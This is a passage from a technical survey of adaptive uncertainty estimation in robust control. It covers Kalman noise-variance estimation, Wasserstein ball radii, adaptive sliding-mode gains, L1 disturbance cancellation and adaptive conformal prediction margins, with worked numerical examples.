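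The data must also be informative about the model. If x(t) is close to zero, a step provides almost no information about a, because the predicted next state is near zero for any reasonable value of a. A good controller tends to keep the state near its target, so it produces little informative data. Li, Yu and colleagues note that adding a small random input to a robust MPC controller solves this, though the input is itself a disturbance.

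No W is valid for noise that has no maximum size. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on each disturbance with a limit on the sample covariance, which describes the average size and direction of the noise. If large disturbances are at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution, the resulting set contains the true parameters with high probability after a finite number of samples, whereas set membership with a valid W contains them with certainty.

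Set membership keeps every past measurement as a constraint on the model, so if the parameter a drifts from 1.0 to 1.2, the old measurements rule out the new value. The engineer can drop old measurements, or widen the set of possible parameters at each step by the most they could have changed. Widening the set requires the engineer to assume another magnitude. A tube MPC controller, which tightens its constraints to leave room for the learned disturbance set, must also stay feasible whenever that set grows.

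### Separating sensor noise from motion

A noisy sensor's errors also enter the residual. Methods for separating them from the disturbance usually treat both as random with an average of zero. Here Q is the variance of the disturbance (not the value function of the earlier sections) and R is the variance of the sensor noise.

A random walk shows how the separation works. The state changes as x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t) and the sensor returns y(t) = x(t) + v(t), where all the w and v are independent. The difference between successive measurements is

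d(t) = y(t+1) − y(t) = w(t) + v(t+1) − v(t),

so its variance is Q + 2R. The sensor error v(t+1) enters d(t) with a plus sign and d(t+1) with a minus sign, which gives neighbouring differences a covariance of −R. If the measured variance is 9 and the measured covariance is −4, then R = 4 and Q = 9 − 2 × 4 = 1.

Here the estimate of Q is a small difference between two larger numbers, so small relative errors in those numbers cause a large relative error in Q. If the noise is Gaussian and the true values are Q = 1 and R = 4, the estimate of Q from n differences has a standard error of about 12.9/√n. With 100 differences, the standard error is about 1.3, which is larger than Q itself, so the estimate can easily be negative. Reducing the standard error to 0.13 takes about 10,000 differences. Maximum-likelihood methods use the data more efficiently, but when the variances drift, they too must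 trade off using enough data against using only recent data.

Data from this system cannot reveal a constant sensor offset. If the sensor reads half a metre too high at every step, the half metre cancels in every difference between measurements. If the offset drifts as a random walk, its variance is added to the estimate of Q, as if the state had moved. A second sensor or a known reference point can reveal the offset. If a system is known to settle at zero, its average measurement also shows the offset, but only if the disturbance has no constant part.

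Separating Q from R also requires the state to depend on its past values. In a system where x(t+1) = w(t), it does not, and the measurements are uncorrelated, with variance Q + R. The data then determine only this sum, so attributing all the variance to the sensor fits them as well as attributing it all to the disturbance.

Adaptive Kalman filters estimate these variances while the controller runs. An ordinary Kalman filter predicts the next state, calculates the variance P of its prediction error from the assumed Q and R, and then moves the prediction towards the measurement by a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the gap between them, called the innovation. For the random walk with Q = 1 and R = 4, the filter settles at P = 2.56 and K = 0.39, and its innovations should have a variance of P + R = 6.56. An innovation-based adaptive filter compares this expected variance with C, the average of the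 squared innovations over a recent window. If it adjusts only R, it sets R to C − P.

Suppose the sensor deteriorates and the true R rises to 16. With the old settings, C rises to 21.5 and the rule sets R to 21.5 − 2.6 = 18.9. This estimate is too high because the filter's predictions are now less accurate than its calculated P indicates. Once the filter recalculates P and K, the next correction gives 15.7, and further corrections approach 16. These figures assume a window long enough to average out random variation.

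Suppose instead that the sensor is unchanged but the variance of the disturbance rises from 1 to 10.4. C again rises to 21.5, so the rule again sets R to 18.9. The filter then gives the sensor less weight, when it should give it more because the state is moving more. An adaptive filter that uses only the size of the innovations cannot distinguish the two cases, but the correlation between successive innovations does. This correlation is zero in a correctly tuned filter. In this example, it is −0.14 when the sensor is noisier than assumed and +0.42 when the disturbance is larger than assumed.

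A variational filter estimates a probability distribution for the noise variance R alongside the state. The exact joint distribution is hard to compute, so the filter approximates it with two separate ones, a Gaussian for the state and an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β for R. It uses β/α as its estimate of R. At each step, the filter updates the state using this estimate, adds 1/2 to α, and adds to β half the sum of the state's remaining variance and the squared gap between the measurement and the updated state. It repeats the state and β calculations a few times until they converge. Before the next step, it multiplies α and β by a forgetting factor. With a factor of 0.99, α settles at 50, which corresponds to a memory of about 100 measurements and a standard error of about 14% in R. The usual version assumes Q is known, so an error in Q distorts its estimate of R.

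The engineer converts a variance into an assumed magnitude by choosing a multiple of the standard deviation. In the random-walk example, a radius of two standard deviations is 4.0 around the raw measurement but 2.5 around the filtered estimate. The smaller ball depends on the filter's variances being right. If R rises to 16 and the filter does not adapt, the ball of radius 2.5 contains the true state only 76% of the time, down from 95%. An attacker who knows the filter can do more damage by choosing sensor errors that keep the innovations looking normal.

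### The radius of a ball of distributions

Residuals can also set the centre and radius of an uncertainty set that is a ball of probability distributions. In *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, Wu, Ning and Shi (2025) subtract the model's prediction from each recorded trajectory, which leaves a sequence of disturbances. The ball is centred on the distribution that gives each of the N sequences equal probability, and its radius is ε. The radius is measured in Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

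If the samples are independent, come from one fixed distribution and are rarely very large, then for ε up to 1 the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ N ε^max(m,2)),

where m is the number of components in a sample and c₁ and c₂ are constants. To calibrate the radius, the engineer sets this probability to the desired confidence and solves for ε. For m above 2, the radius shrinks only as N^(−1/m). A sample is a whole sequence, so m grows with the planning horizon. Halving the radius takes four times as many samples in one dimension and about 16,000 times as many in 14. The constants also depend on how heavy the tails of the unknown distribution are, so the formula shows how the radius scales better than it shows what the radius should be.

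In *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control*, Gim, Yang and Kim (2026) calculated radii by simulation for a one-dimensional disturbance. They chose the true distribution, so they could draw 1,000 data sets of each size and find the radius within which the true distribution lay for 90% of them. They also tested the bootstrap, because an engineer does not know the true distribution. The bootstrap draws new data sets from the existing one and measures their distance from it. For the system ẋ = u + w, where w is the disturbance and the input u is limited to between −1 and 1, they proved that a radius θ below 1 has the same effect on the plan as reducing the maximum input from 1 to 1 − θ.

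| Samples N | Radius for 90% | Input left in the plan | How often the bootstrap ball contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.360 | 0.640 | 81.5% |
| 30 | 0.207 | 0.793 | 86.8% |
| 100 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 89.9% |
| 300 | 0.067 | 0.933 | 88.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.964 | 89.1% |

With ten samples, the controller plans as if it had lost over a third of its power, and the bootstrap radius is too small nearly twice as often as intended. The 90% confidence level also applies only to a single ball calculated from a fixed number of samples. If the controller recalculates the ball at every step, the probability that all the balls contain the truth may be below 90%, much as a 1% risk per step did not keep the running maximum safe for 100 steps.

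Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, bound what the radius costs. They consider linear systems with a quadratic cost, and compare the robust controller with one that is optimal for the true distribution. If the ball contains the truth, the robust controller's cost exceeds the optimum by at most a fraction

2ρ(2β + ρ)/s,

where ρ is the radius, β² is the largest variance of the sample in any direction and s is the smallest true variance in any direction. With both variances equal to 1, a radius of 0.01 costs at most 4% and a radius of 0.1 at most 42%. At a radius of 1 the limit is 600%, because the squared term has begun to matter. In 14 dimensions, guaranteeing the reduction from 0.1 to 0.01 would take about 10^14 times as many samples.

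Their 14-dimensional experiment suggests that good performance requires far less data than the formula prescribes. They used between 50 and 50,000 samples, far fewer than the theorem requires, and their estimates indicated that the true distribution often lay outside the ball. The bound on the cost often held anyway. With 50 or 100 samples, a small positive radius gave a lower true cost than relying on the samples alone, because it kept the controller from fitting chance features of the data. With many more samples, every increase in the radius raised the cost.

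Al Taha and Bitar (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, found a similar pattern over a much wider range of radii. A moderate radius improved on the controller that used the samples alone, but at very large radii the controller that minimized worst-case cost over a Wasserstein ball did worse than that baseline. The harm also depended on what the controller minimized. One of their own controllers minimizes the worst-case extra cost relative to a controller that foresees every disturbance. When disturbances were uncorrelated over time, it came to match the optimal controller as its radius grew, so an overestimate was harmless. Because the best radius depends on the unknown distribution, Al Taha and Bitar suggest approximating that radius by testing candidate values on data held back from the design.

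Wu and colleagues change the shape of the ball as well as its size. They use the controller's performance to learn a distance that weights directions differently, and they enlarge the radius so that the new ball contains the old one, which preserves the guarantee. The worst case over the new ball is therefore at least as bad as over the original, so any gain has to come from how the controller behaves in practice. In their experiments, the controller performed better with the learned shape than with the conventional ball.

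Drift undermines the calibration because all these guarantees assume samples from one fixed distribution. Gim and colleagues' results bound how much a change in the distribution can affect the cost, but the size of the change must be supplied. In their one-dimensional example, where total cost lies between 0 and 1, moving the centre of the ball by a distance D changes the controller's optimal worst-case cost by at most 0.65D.

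Suppose the true distribution moves by at most δ per step, and the controller uses the last L samples. On average these are about L/2 steps old, so the distribution they represent can be δL/2 away from the current one. Gim and colleagues' one-dimensional radii are close to 1.14/√L, and if sampling error stays about the same under slow drift, the ball needs a radius of roughly

1.14/√L + δL/2.

With δ = 0.001, the best window is about 110 samples and the radius is 0.16. Using 1,000 samples would reduce the first term to 0.036 but raise the second to 0.5. If a controller ignored the drift and used a radius of 0.036, its ball would be far too small to guarantee that it contains the current distribution. Testing candidate radii on held-back data does not solve this, because those data also come from the past.

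## Raising a feedback gain until it dominates the disturbance

In sliding mode control, the assumed magnitude is a feedback gain, as in the earlier example of a controller that always pushes the state towards zero. The controller tracks one number, σ, which here measures how far the system is from where it should be (it is not a standard deviation, as it was earlier). The controller pushes σ towards zero with a constant strength K, the gain:

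dσ/dt = u + d, with u = −K sign(σ),

where d is the disturbance and sign(σ) is +1 or −1. For a robot arm, σ might be the velocity error plus a multiple of the position error, so that the position error dies away once σ stays at zero.

The gain K must exceed D, the maximum size of the disturbance d. Then σ reaches zero within |σ(0)|/(K − D) seconds. With D = 1, K = 3 and σ(0) = 1, this takes at most half a second. Edwards and Shtessel treat such gains as bounds on the uncertainty and say that adaptation should make the gains as small as possible while still keeping σ at zero.

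An engineer who does not know D cannot just choose a very large K, because real motors and sensors respond with a delay. Once σ reaches zero, the input switches rapidly between −K and +K, but the delay makes σ overshoot before the push reverses, so the system oscillates. Engineers call this chattering, and *The Bode Plots for Sliding-Mode Control Design* (2025) attributes it to high gain acting on fast dynamics that the model leaves out. The oscillation grows with K and can wear out the actuator.

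### Gains that rise, and gains that also fall

The simplest adaptation rule, which Huang, Kuo and Chang introduced in 2008, raises the gain whenever σ is not zero:

dK/dt = c|σ|,

where the constant c sets the speed. This works without any bound on d, but it overshoots. Suppose that K and σ start at zero and a constant disturbance D sets in. As long as σ is positive, the quantity (K − D)² + cσ² does not change. It starts at D², so K must equal 2D when σ returns to zero. With c = 100, a gust of strength 4 that lasts a third of a second leaves the gain at 8 for good, even if the disturbance never exceeds 1 again.

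Noise makes this worse. Song, Zuo and Basin (2020) point out in *New Class K_infinity Function-Based Adaptive Sliding Mode Control Design* that the measured σ is never exactly zero, so the gain never stops rising. If noise keeps the average of |σ| at 0.001, a gain with c = 100 rises by 360 in an hour.

Plestan, Shtessel and colleagues let the gain fall as well. Their 2010 paper, *New methodologies for adaptive sliding mode control*, aims to avoid overestimating the disturbance and tests its rules on an electropneumatic actuator. One of them raises K outside a small band around zero and lowers it inside:

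dK/dt = c|σ| · sign(|σ| − ε), as long as K is above a small floor.

*Adaptive sliding mode control without knowledge of uncertainty bounds* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2018) restates the rule with dK/dt = 0 when the gain is at or below the floor. Taken literally, this would keep the gain from rising again, so a designer should use a small positive rate there instead.

A gain that has fallen in a calm period is too low when the next disturbance arrives. If K is near zero when a constant disturbance D pushes σ out of the band, the same conserved quantity shows that σ will reach √(ε² + D²/c) before K reaches D. The limit on σ is therefore larger than ε and depends on D, so the engineer cannot set it in advance, as *Barrier Function-Based Adaptive Continuous Higher-Order Sliding Mode Controllers with Unbounded Perturbations* (2022) notes. *Practical stabilization of perturbed integrator chains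 with unknown bounds* (2016) explains more generally that an adaptive gain cannot respond immediately to a sudden change, so when the disturbance's bounds are unknown, the controller can only keep σ near zero rather than exactly at zero.

The width of the band is also hard to choose. A controller that updates every τ seconds moves σ by about Kτ per update. If Kτ is more than 2ε, σ cannot stay inside the band even without a disturbance. The rule then raises K, which makes the next step larger. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, this runaway begins once K exceeds 20. A wider band prevents it but allows a larger error.

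Liao and colleagues object that the rule adapts unevenly, because its speed is proportional to |σ|. With c = 100 and an average |σ| of 0.001, the gain takes 70 seconds to fall from 8 to 1. They replace the rule with

dK/dt = (1/ρ) · [1 − 2φ²/(|σ| + φ)²],

where φ sets the width of the band and ρ sets the speed. This rate always lies between −1/ρ and 1/ρ, and is close to −1/ρ when σ is near zero. With ρ = 1, the same fall takes about 7 seconds. In their simulations the new rule also smoothed out the chattering, but the limit on σ still depends on the unknown D.

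Another approach measures the disturbance from the switching. While σ stays near zero, the average push must balance d, so the average of sign(σ) is d/K. If K = 4 and σ is positive 62.5% of the time, the average is 0.25 and the disturbance is 1. The controller can then lower K to slightly above 1. But the version Liao and colleagues describe needs an upper limit on the gain known to exceed D, and the low-pass filter that computes the average adds a delay.

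### A gain that depends on the distance to a barrier

In 2018 Obeid, Fridman and colleagues proposed a gain with no memory. The gain first rises as in the 2008 rule until |σ| is at most δ/2, where δ is the largest error the engineer will accept. From then on it is

K = |σ| / (δ − |σ|).

The gain is zero at σ = 0 and grows without limit as |σ| approaches δ, which acts as a barrier. Under a constant disturbance of size D, σ stops moving when the gain equals D:

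|σ| / (δ − |σ|) = D, so |σ| = δD/(1 + D).

The balance point is 0.5δ for D = 1, 0.8δ for D = 4, and 0.99δ for D = 99, so σ stays inside the barrier even under a large disturbance. The gain is never larger than it has to be and falls as soon as the disturbance does. The input does not chatter because it passes smoothly through zero. However, σ no longer returns to zero while the disturbance lasts.

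The table compares the rules for a constant disturbance that starts when K is zero, with c = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. It assumes continuous, exact measurements and an actuator of unlimited strength.

| Rule | Largest error, D = 1 | Largest error, D = 4 | Highest gain, D = 1 | Highest gain, D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rises | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2 | 8 |
| Rises and falls | 0.14 | 0.41 | 2 | 8 |
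| Barrier | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1 | 4 |

### Weak actuators and slow updates

The barrier works only if the actuator can supply the gain. Song and colleagues simulated a barrier of 0.1 with the disturbance d = 2 sin(t) and an input limited to 1.9. The disturbance exceeds this limit by at most 0.1, for about 0.6 seconds in each half cycle. The actuator saturates at σ = 0.066, and the excess force then moves σ by another 0.042, just past the barrier. In the simulation, σ crossed the barrier after about 5 seconds and did not return.

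σ never came back because the formula changes sign outside the barrier. At σ = 0.2, the gain is 0.2/(0.1 − 0.2) = −2, so the controller pushes σ further away. Song and colleagues replace the formula with one that keeps growing as σ moves away from zero. In the same test, σ left the band briefly and returned once the disturbance weakened. But the size of their band again depends on D. With their settings, the limit on σ is 0.098 for a disturbance of 2 and 0.17 for a disturbance of 4.

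Digital control causes a more basic problem because the input stays constant between updates. *Discrete implementations of sliding-mode controllers with barrier-function adaptations require a revised framework* (Ovalle, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proves that no controller can then keep σ within a preset limit against a disturbance of unknown size. However strong the control input, a large enough disturbance will carry σ past the limit before the next measurement.

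They therefore assume that the disturbance is always weaker than the actuator, and show that the barrier holds if the time between updates satisfies

τ < δ/(gU + 1)²,

where U is the actuator's maximum output and g is the largest factor by which the system can amplify the input. In one of their simulations, δ = 0.01, U = 5 and g = 1.5, so the controller must update more than 7,000 times a second. It did so, and kept σ inside the barrier against a disturbance of up to 4.4 without saturating the actuator. They also repair the sign error, by applying the actuator's full force towards zero whenever σ is beyond the point where the barrier formula would demand more than U.

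The proof still requires a bound on the disturbance, but the bound no longer has to be tight. The engineer now assumes this bound when choosing the motor instead of when choosing K. If the true disturbance is much smaller than the motor's strength, the gain decreases to match it, but the guarantee fails if the disturbance exceeds that strength.

*Safe Sliding Mode Control in Position for Double Integrator Systems* (2025) uses the barrier gain for systems whose position must stay within limits. It doesn't assume a known bound on the disturbance, but has to overestimate the disturbance in another part of the gain. On spacecraft, a high gain combined with a large error requires more thrust than is available. *Adaptive sliding mode formation control for space interferometer missions* (2026) therefore adapts the weight of the position error within σ, keeping it between two preset values. The weight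 falls when the error is large, to limit control effort, and rises when the error is small, to improve accuracy.

### Noise, and disturbances that grow with the state

Measurement noise affects the barrier gain most when the disturbance is large. The slope of the input as a function of σ is δ/(δ − |σ|)², which equals (1 + D)²/δ at the balance point. Noise therefore changes the input 4 times as much for D = 1 as for no disturbance, and 25 times as much for D = 4. With D = 4, σ is at 0.8δ, and a measurement error of just over 0.2δ away from zero reverses the sign of the original formula. The repaired law of Ovalle and colleagues does not change sign, but they leave the analysis of noise to later work.

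*Some Reflections on Sliding Mode Designs in Control Systems* (2025) criticizes the field more broadly. It argues that high gain amplifies noise and that papers rarely plot the control signal, which would often show switching too fast for any real actuator. It also objects that the proofs treat the system's own dynamics as a disturbance and assume a limit on how fast they can grow, which rules out many physical systems.

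Air resistance, for example, grows with the square of speed. A constant bound D on drag holds only if the speed is bounded, but bounded speed is part of what the stability proof is supposed to establish. Li, Liu and Baldi (2026), in *Boundary-layer control with unstructured uncertainties with application to adaptive autopilots*, avoid this circularity by letting the gain depend on the state:

K = θ₀ + θ₁r + θ₂r²,

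where r measures the size of the tracking error, its rate of change and its accumulated total. In the simpler of their two versions, each coefficient follows

dθᵢ/dt = |σ|rⁱ − βᵢθᵢ.

The first term raises the coefficient when there is an error, and the second makes it decay, so the gain falls again after a burst. But the constant coefficient θ₀ can hold its value only while |σ| averages β₀θ₀, so some error must remain. The proof shows that the error enters a bounded region in finite time, and the region's size depends on the vehicle's unknown constants. The method outperformed the standard ArduPilot autopilot and an earlier adaptive sliding mode controller when autopilot software flew a simulated aircraft.

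### Cancelling the disturbance instead

All these rules let the controller tolerate larger disturbances. L1 adaptive control instead estimates the current disturbance and subtracts it from the input. In *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies With L1 Adaptive Control*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) add L1 control to a policy trained on an undisturbed system, without changing the policy. If the cancellation works, the disturbed system behaves like the one in training, so the controller does not have to be more cautious.

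The method runs a model of the undisturbed system alongside the real one. For a single state x, with w for the total disturbance and ŵ for its estimate, the predicted state x̂ follows

dx̂/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + ŵ − a(x̂ − x),

where f and g describe the undisturbed dynamics and a is a positive constant. Every T seconds, the controller updates the estimate from the prediction error:

ŵ = −a/(e^(aT) − 1) · (x̂ − x).

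It passes the estimate through a low-pass filter, which removes fast fluctuations, and subtracts the result from the policy's action.

If w is constant, the estimate settles at e^(−aT) times the true value after a single update. With a = 10 and T = 0.005 seconds, as in some of the simulations, the estimate is about 95% of the true value. In an extended version of the paper, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove that for disturbances that change at a limited rate, the error after the first update shrinks to zero as T does. The theory assumes noise-free measurements, but any error in measuring x is multiplied by roughly 1/T in the estimate, so faster updates also amplify noise.

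In hardware tests, Cheng and colleagues compared three policies for swinging a Pendubot up from hanging and balancing it upright. A Pendubot is a two-link arm with a motor only at the first joint. They trained one policy with PILCO, which learns a model of the system, and one with soft actor-critic (SAC), which does not. The third, DR-SAC, used SAC with randomly varied masses and motor strength. They then ran six scenarios with various combinations of changed motor effectiveness, masses added to the second link, and a rubber band pulling on the arm.

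All three policies succeeded on the unmodified arm, with and without L1. With L1, PILCO succeeded in every scenario, and SAC failed only in the one with the largest changes in mass and motor strength. DR-SAC failed in that scenario without L1 and succeeded with it. The paper records each combination only as a success or a failure, so these tests give no failure rates.

Most of the hardware runs used a = 150 and T = 0.005. By the formula above, the estimate would settle at only 47% of a constant disturbance, and the policy's feedback would have to handle the rest. In one scenario, the researchers had to lower the filter's bandwidth from 150 to 100 for DR-SAC because the arm vibrated strongly when upright. DR-SAC already responded forcefully to errors, so cancellation can also have the problems of high gain.

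In simulation, the policies with L1 earned only slightly less reward after a 70% loss of motor effectiveness, while DR-SAC alone did much worse. With L1, a simulated quadrotor also flew close to its ideal path when its mass and inertia were multiplied by 2 to 5. L1 helped in horizontal wind too, but the quadrotor still flew visibly off the ideal path. The controller can cancel only matched disturbances, which act through the same channel as the input. A quadrotor's propellers cannot push sideways unless it tilts, so much of the wind's effect is unmatched.

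Cancellation also requires knowing the disturbance's direction and current value, whereas a switching gain requires only a bound on its size. *Robust data-driven model-reference control of linear perturbed systems via sliding mode generation* (2026) reconstructs the disturbance from recorded data too roughly to cancel it, but well enough to estimate a bound for the gain. For learned policies, Cheng and colleagues suggest training the policy to tolerate unmatched disturbances and letting L1 cancel the matched ones during operation.

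## Resizing the uncertainty set from prediction errors

A controller can also adjust the perturbation size it assumes without estimating or cancelling the disturbance. At each step, it predicts a set that should contain the next outcome, then enlarges the set if the outcome falls outside it or shrinks it slightly if the outcome falls inside. This rule requires no model of where the errors come from, and they do not have to follow one fixed distribution.

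### Conformal prediction and its adaptive version

Conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into a set. The engineer chooses a target miss rate α, such as 10%, and a score that measures how far a prediction was from the truth. In the simplest case, the score is the distance between the two. The method sorts the n past scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. The set contains every outcome within q of the new prediction. With 99 scores and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score.

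If the old scores and the new one are exchangeable, the new score exceeds q at most 10% of the time, by the same ranking argument as for the running maximum. The running maximum is the special case of conformal prediction with α = 1/(n + 1), and both have the same weakness when errors grow.

Gibbs and Candes (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the requirement of exchangeability. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), replaces the fixed α with a working value α(t). The set at step t uses the (1 − α(t)) quantile of the past scores. After seeing the outcome, the controller updates

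α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.009 and a covered step raises it by 0.001. A lower α(t) means a higher quantile and so a larger set. The changes balance when one step in ten is a miss.

The set contains every possible outcome if α(t) falls to 0 or below, and it is empty if α(t) reaches 1. The long-run guarantee depends on both of these cases.

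### Why the average comes out right

Let M be the number of misses in the first T steps. Adding up all T updates gives

α(T+1) − α(1) = γ(αT − M),

and therefore

M/T − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

The average miss rate differs from the target only by the distance α(t) has moved, divided by γT. That distance is limited. When α(t) is at or below 0, the set contains everything, so a miss is impossible and α(t) must rise. When α(t) is at or above 1, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and α(t) must fall. Each step changes α(t) by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. This gives the bound

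|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

The argument does not depend on the distribution of the errors, so it holds even if the errors drift, an attacker chooses them, or they shift because the controller has changed its own behaviour.

With α(1) = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the bound allows a deviation of 0.091 after 1,000 steps, so the miss rate could be between 0.9% and 19.1%. The upper limit on the miss rate can be tightened, because the rate exceeds the target only if α(t) ends below its starting value, and from 0.1 it can fall by at most 0.11. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, use this one-sided limit on the deviation, (α(1) + γ)/(γT). Here it equals 0.011, so the miss rate is at most 11.1% over the 1,000 steps. Over the first 100 steps, it is at most 21%.

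A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the set less stable. With γ = 0.1, two misses in a row lower α(t) from 0.1 to −0.08, which makes the set unbounded. Useless sets can also satisfy the bound. For example, a method that returned every possible outcome on nine of every ten steps and an empty set on the other would have a miss rate of exactly 10%.

### What the average hides

Suppose the wind dies down steadily for 400 steps, so that each prediction error is smaller than all the earlier ones. Every step is covered, and α(t) rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The threshold is now only the median of the past errors. Then a storm arrives and makes every error larger than any in the record.

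| After step | α(t) | Quantile in use | Misses so far | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 90% | 0 | – |
| 400 | 0.500 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 420 | 0.320 | 68% | 20 | 4.8% |
| 445 | 0.095 | 90.5% | 45 | 10.1% |

The controller misses 45 times in a row before storm errors make up just over a tenth of the record and α(t) is low enough for the threshold to fall among them. At 20 steps a second, those misses last more than two seconds. The miss rate over the whole run is still about 10%, and an engineer watching the running average would not see it pass the target until the 45th miss.

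If the storm's errors kept growing, the burst could last for 56 misses, after which α(t) drops below zero and the set becomes unbounded. With γ = 0.05, recovery from the same point would take at most 12 misses, but a calm of only 80 steps would raise α(t) to 0.5.

The average miss rate also doesn't show where the misses happen. A delivery robot might spend 90% of its time in empty corridors and 10% near people. If its sets cover every outcome in the corridors and miss every outcome near people, its average miss rate still matches the 10% target.

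### Unbounded sets and late feedback

If α(t) starts at 0.1 and γ = 0.01, 12 misses in a row make the set unbounded. A forecaster can report an unbounded set as a sign of ignorance, but a controller that has to plan for one usually has no admissible plan.

At this point, the controller can switch to a cautious backup policy, or the engineer can cap the set's size. A cap at a true upper limit on the error preserves the proof, because misses remain impossible when the set is at the cap. With a lower cap, misses can continue while α(t) falls further below zero. A hundred such misses would take it from 0 to −0.9, and the set would then stay at the cap for 900 covered steps after the storm had passed. Control engineers call this problem windup.

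Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, choose a cap from recorded calibration runs and work out how it affects the guarantee. In their hardware tests, the target miss rate was 20%. The cap raises the guaranteed limit on the miss rate by as much as 25 percentage points, and the finite length of the run raises it by another 17/T, where T is the number of steps. For a ten-second run at 15 steps a second, the limit is about 56%, and it holds with a probability of only 75%. The guarantee also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal point out that this can fail if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions like those the safety system takes.

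Feedback also arrives late. A controller that plans ten steps ahead needs a margin for the tenth step now, but can check whether that margin was large enough only ten steps later. Zhou and colleagues compare each new measurement with several earlier predictions of it. They keep a separate α(t) for each distance into the future, so the margin for the tenth step depends on errors in earlier ten-step predictions. If a storm begins now, that margin cannot fully reflect it for another ten steps.

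### Faster and smoother updates

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) adjusts the threshold directly, and borrows its structure from the proportional-integral-derivative controllers common in industry. The update is

q(t+1) = g(t) + η(miss(t) − α) + r( sum of miss(i) − α over all steps so far ).

The proportional version uses g(t) = q(t) and leaves out r, so the step size η now has the same units as the error. With η = 0.05 metres and α = 0.1, a miss widens the set by 4.5 centimetres and a covered step narrows it by 0.5 centimetres. If the errors jump from 0.1 to 1 metre, the set takes 20 misses to catch up. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that long-run coverage then requires only that the scores are bounded. The engineer does not need to know the bound, but with a larger one, average coverage takes longer to get close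 to the target.

The integral term r widens the set when misses have exceeded the target overall, and narrows it when they have fallen short. This enforces the average miss rate more firmly but does not help with a burst of misses after a calm period. In the storm example, the sum is −40 when the storm arrives and stays negative until the 45th miss, so the integral term narrows the set throughout the burst. The usual choice for r, given in *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2025), uses a tangent function that becomes infinite outside a fixed range, so the set can still become unbounded.

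The derivative part replaces g(t) with a forecast of the next score's quantile, made by a model trained on earlier scores. It can widen the set before a storm that builds gradually, but a sudden gust with no warning in the data will still cause misses.

Another remedy is a later modification of ACI that tunes the step size γ as it runs, so the engineer does not have to know in advance how fast the errors will change. It also keeps regret small over every time interval of a chosen length, which rules out alternating between huge and empty sets.

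Cherenson and Panagou consider a controller that raises its step size after each sudden change. The long-run miss rate still converges to the target if the number of increases grows more slowly than the number of steps, but it can converge much more slowly. Suppose the errors never exceed 1. With a constant step size of 0.01, the miss rate is within about 1 percentage point of the target after 10,000 steps. If the controller raises its step size from 0.01 to 0.1 ten times during those steps, their bound guarantees only that the miss rate is within 22 percentage points of the target.

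### From a set to a margin

The planner adds the threshold q(t) to the obstacle's size. If the robot has a radius of 0.2 metres, a pedestrian has a radius of 0.3 metres and q(t) is 0.4 metres, the robot plans to keep its centre at least 0.9 metres from the pedestrian's predicted position. They cannot collide if the robot follows its plan and the prediction is wrong by no more than 0.4 metres. A collision therefore requires a miss, although most misses cause no collision.

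The controller can instead put the margin on the safety constraint. Zhou and colleagues use a safety function h, which equals the squared distance to the obstacle minus the squared sum of the two radii and is negative in a collision. Their constraint allows h to shrink by no more than a chosen fraction per step. The controller predicts how far the next state will be from breaking this constraint and requires the lower end of the prediction interval to be at least zero. It therefore needs an interval for only one number, even if the state has many components.

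An ordinary conformal interval has the same width in every state, so it has to be wide enough for the states with the noisiest outcomes and is too wide for the rest. Zhou and colleagues train two models, one to estimate a lower limit F_low for each state and the other an upper limit F_high. For a true value y, the score is the larger of F_low − y and y − F_high. ACI then moves both limits outwards by the threshold, or inwards if the threshold is negative.

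They tested this in simulation on a mobile robot and a two-dimensional quadrotor. Each had to pass an obstacle under three types of noise, with 100 runs per type and a target miss rate of 5%. Without a margin, the mobile robot never completed its task safely, and the quadrotor did so in 40% to 45% of the runs. With either kind of adaptive margin, every run was safe.

In this test, the state-dependent interval let the mobile robot pass slightly closer to the obstacle than the fixed-width interval did. The smallest value of h was between 0.006 and 0.012 with the state-dependent interval, versus 0.027 to 0.032 with the fixed-width one. Because the obstacle had a radius of 1 and the robot was a single point, these values correspond to gaps of roughly 0.5% and 1.5% of the obstacle's radius.

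### Errors that the controller cannot observe directly

ACI needs to know after each prediction whether it was right, but Cherenson and Panagou's quadcopter cannot measure the disturbance directly. Their method, staggered integral online conformal prediction, therefore scores the motion over a whole planning horizon. It compares the actual change in state with the change the model predicted, over every sub-interval of the last horizon, and takes the largest difference. If d is the disturbance, the score is

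S = max over τ₁ ≤ τ₂ of ‖ ∫ d(s) ds ‖, with the integral running from τ₁ to τ₂.

Searching all sub-intervals prevents a gust in one direction from cancelling a later gust in the other.

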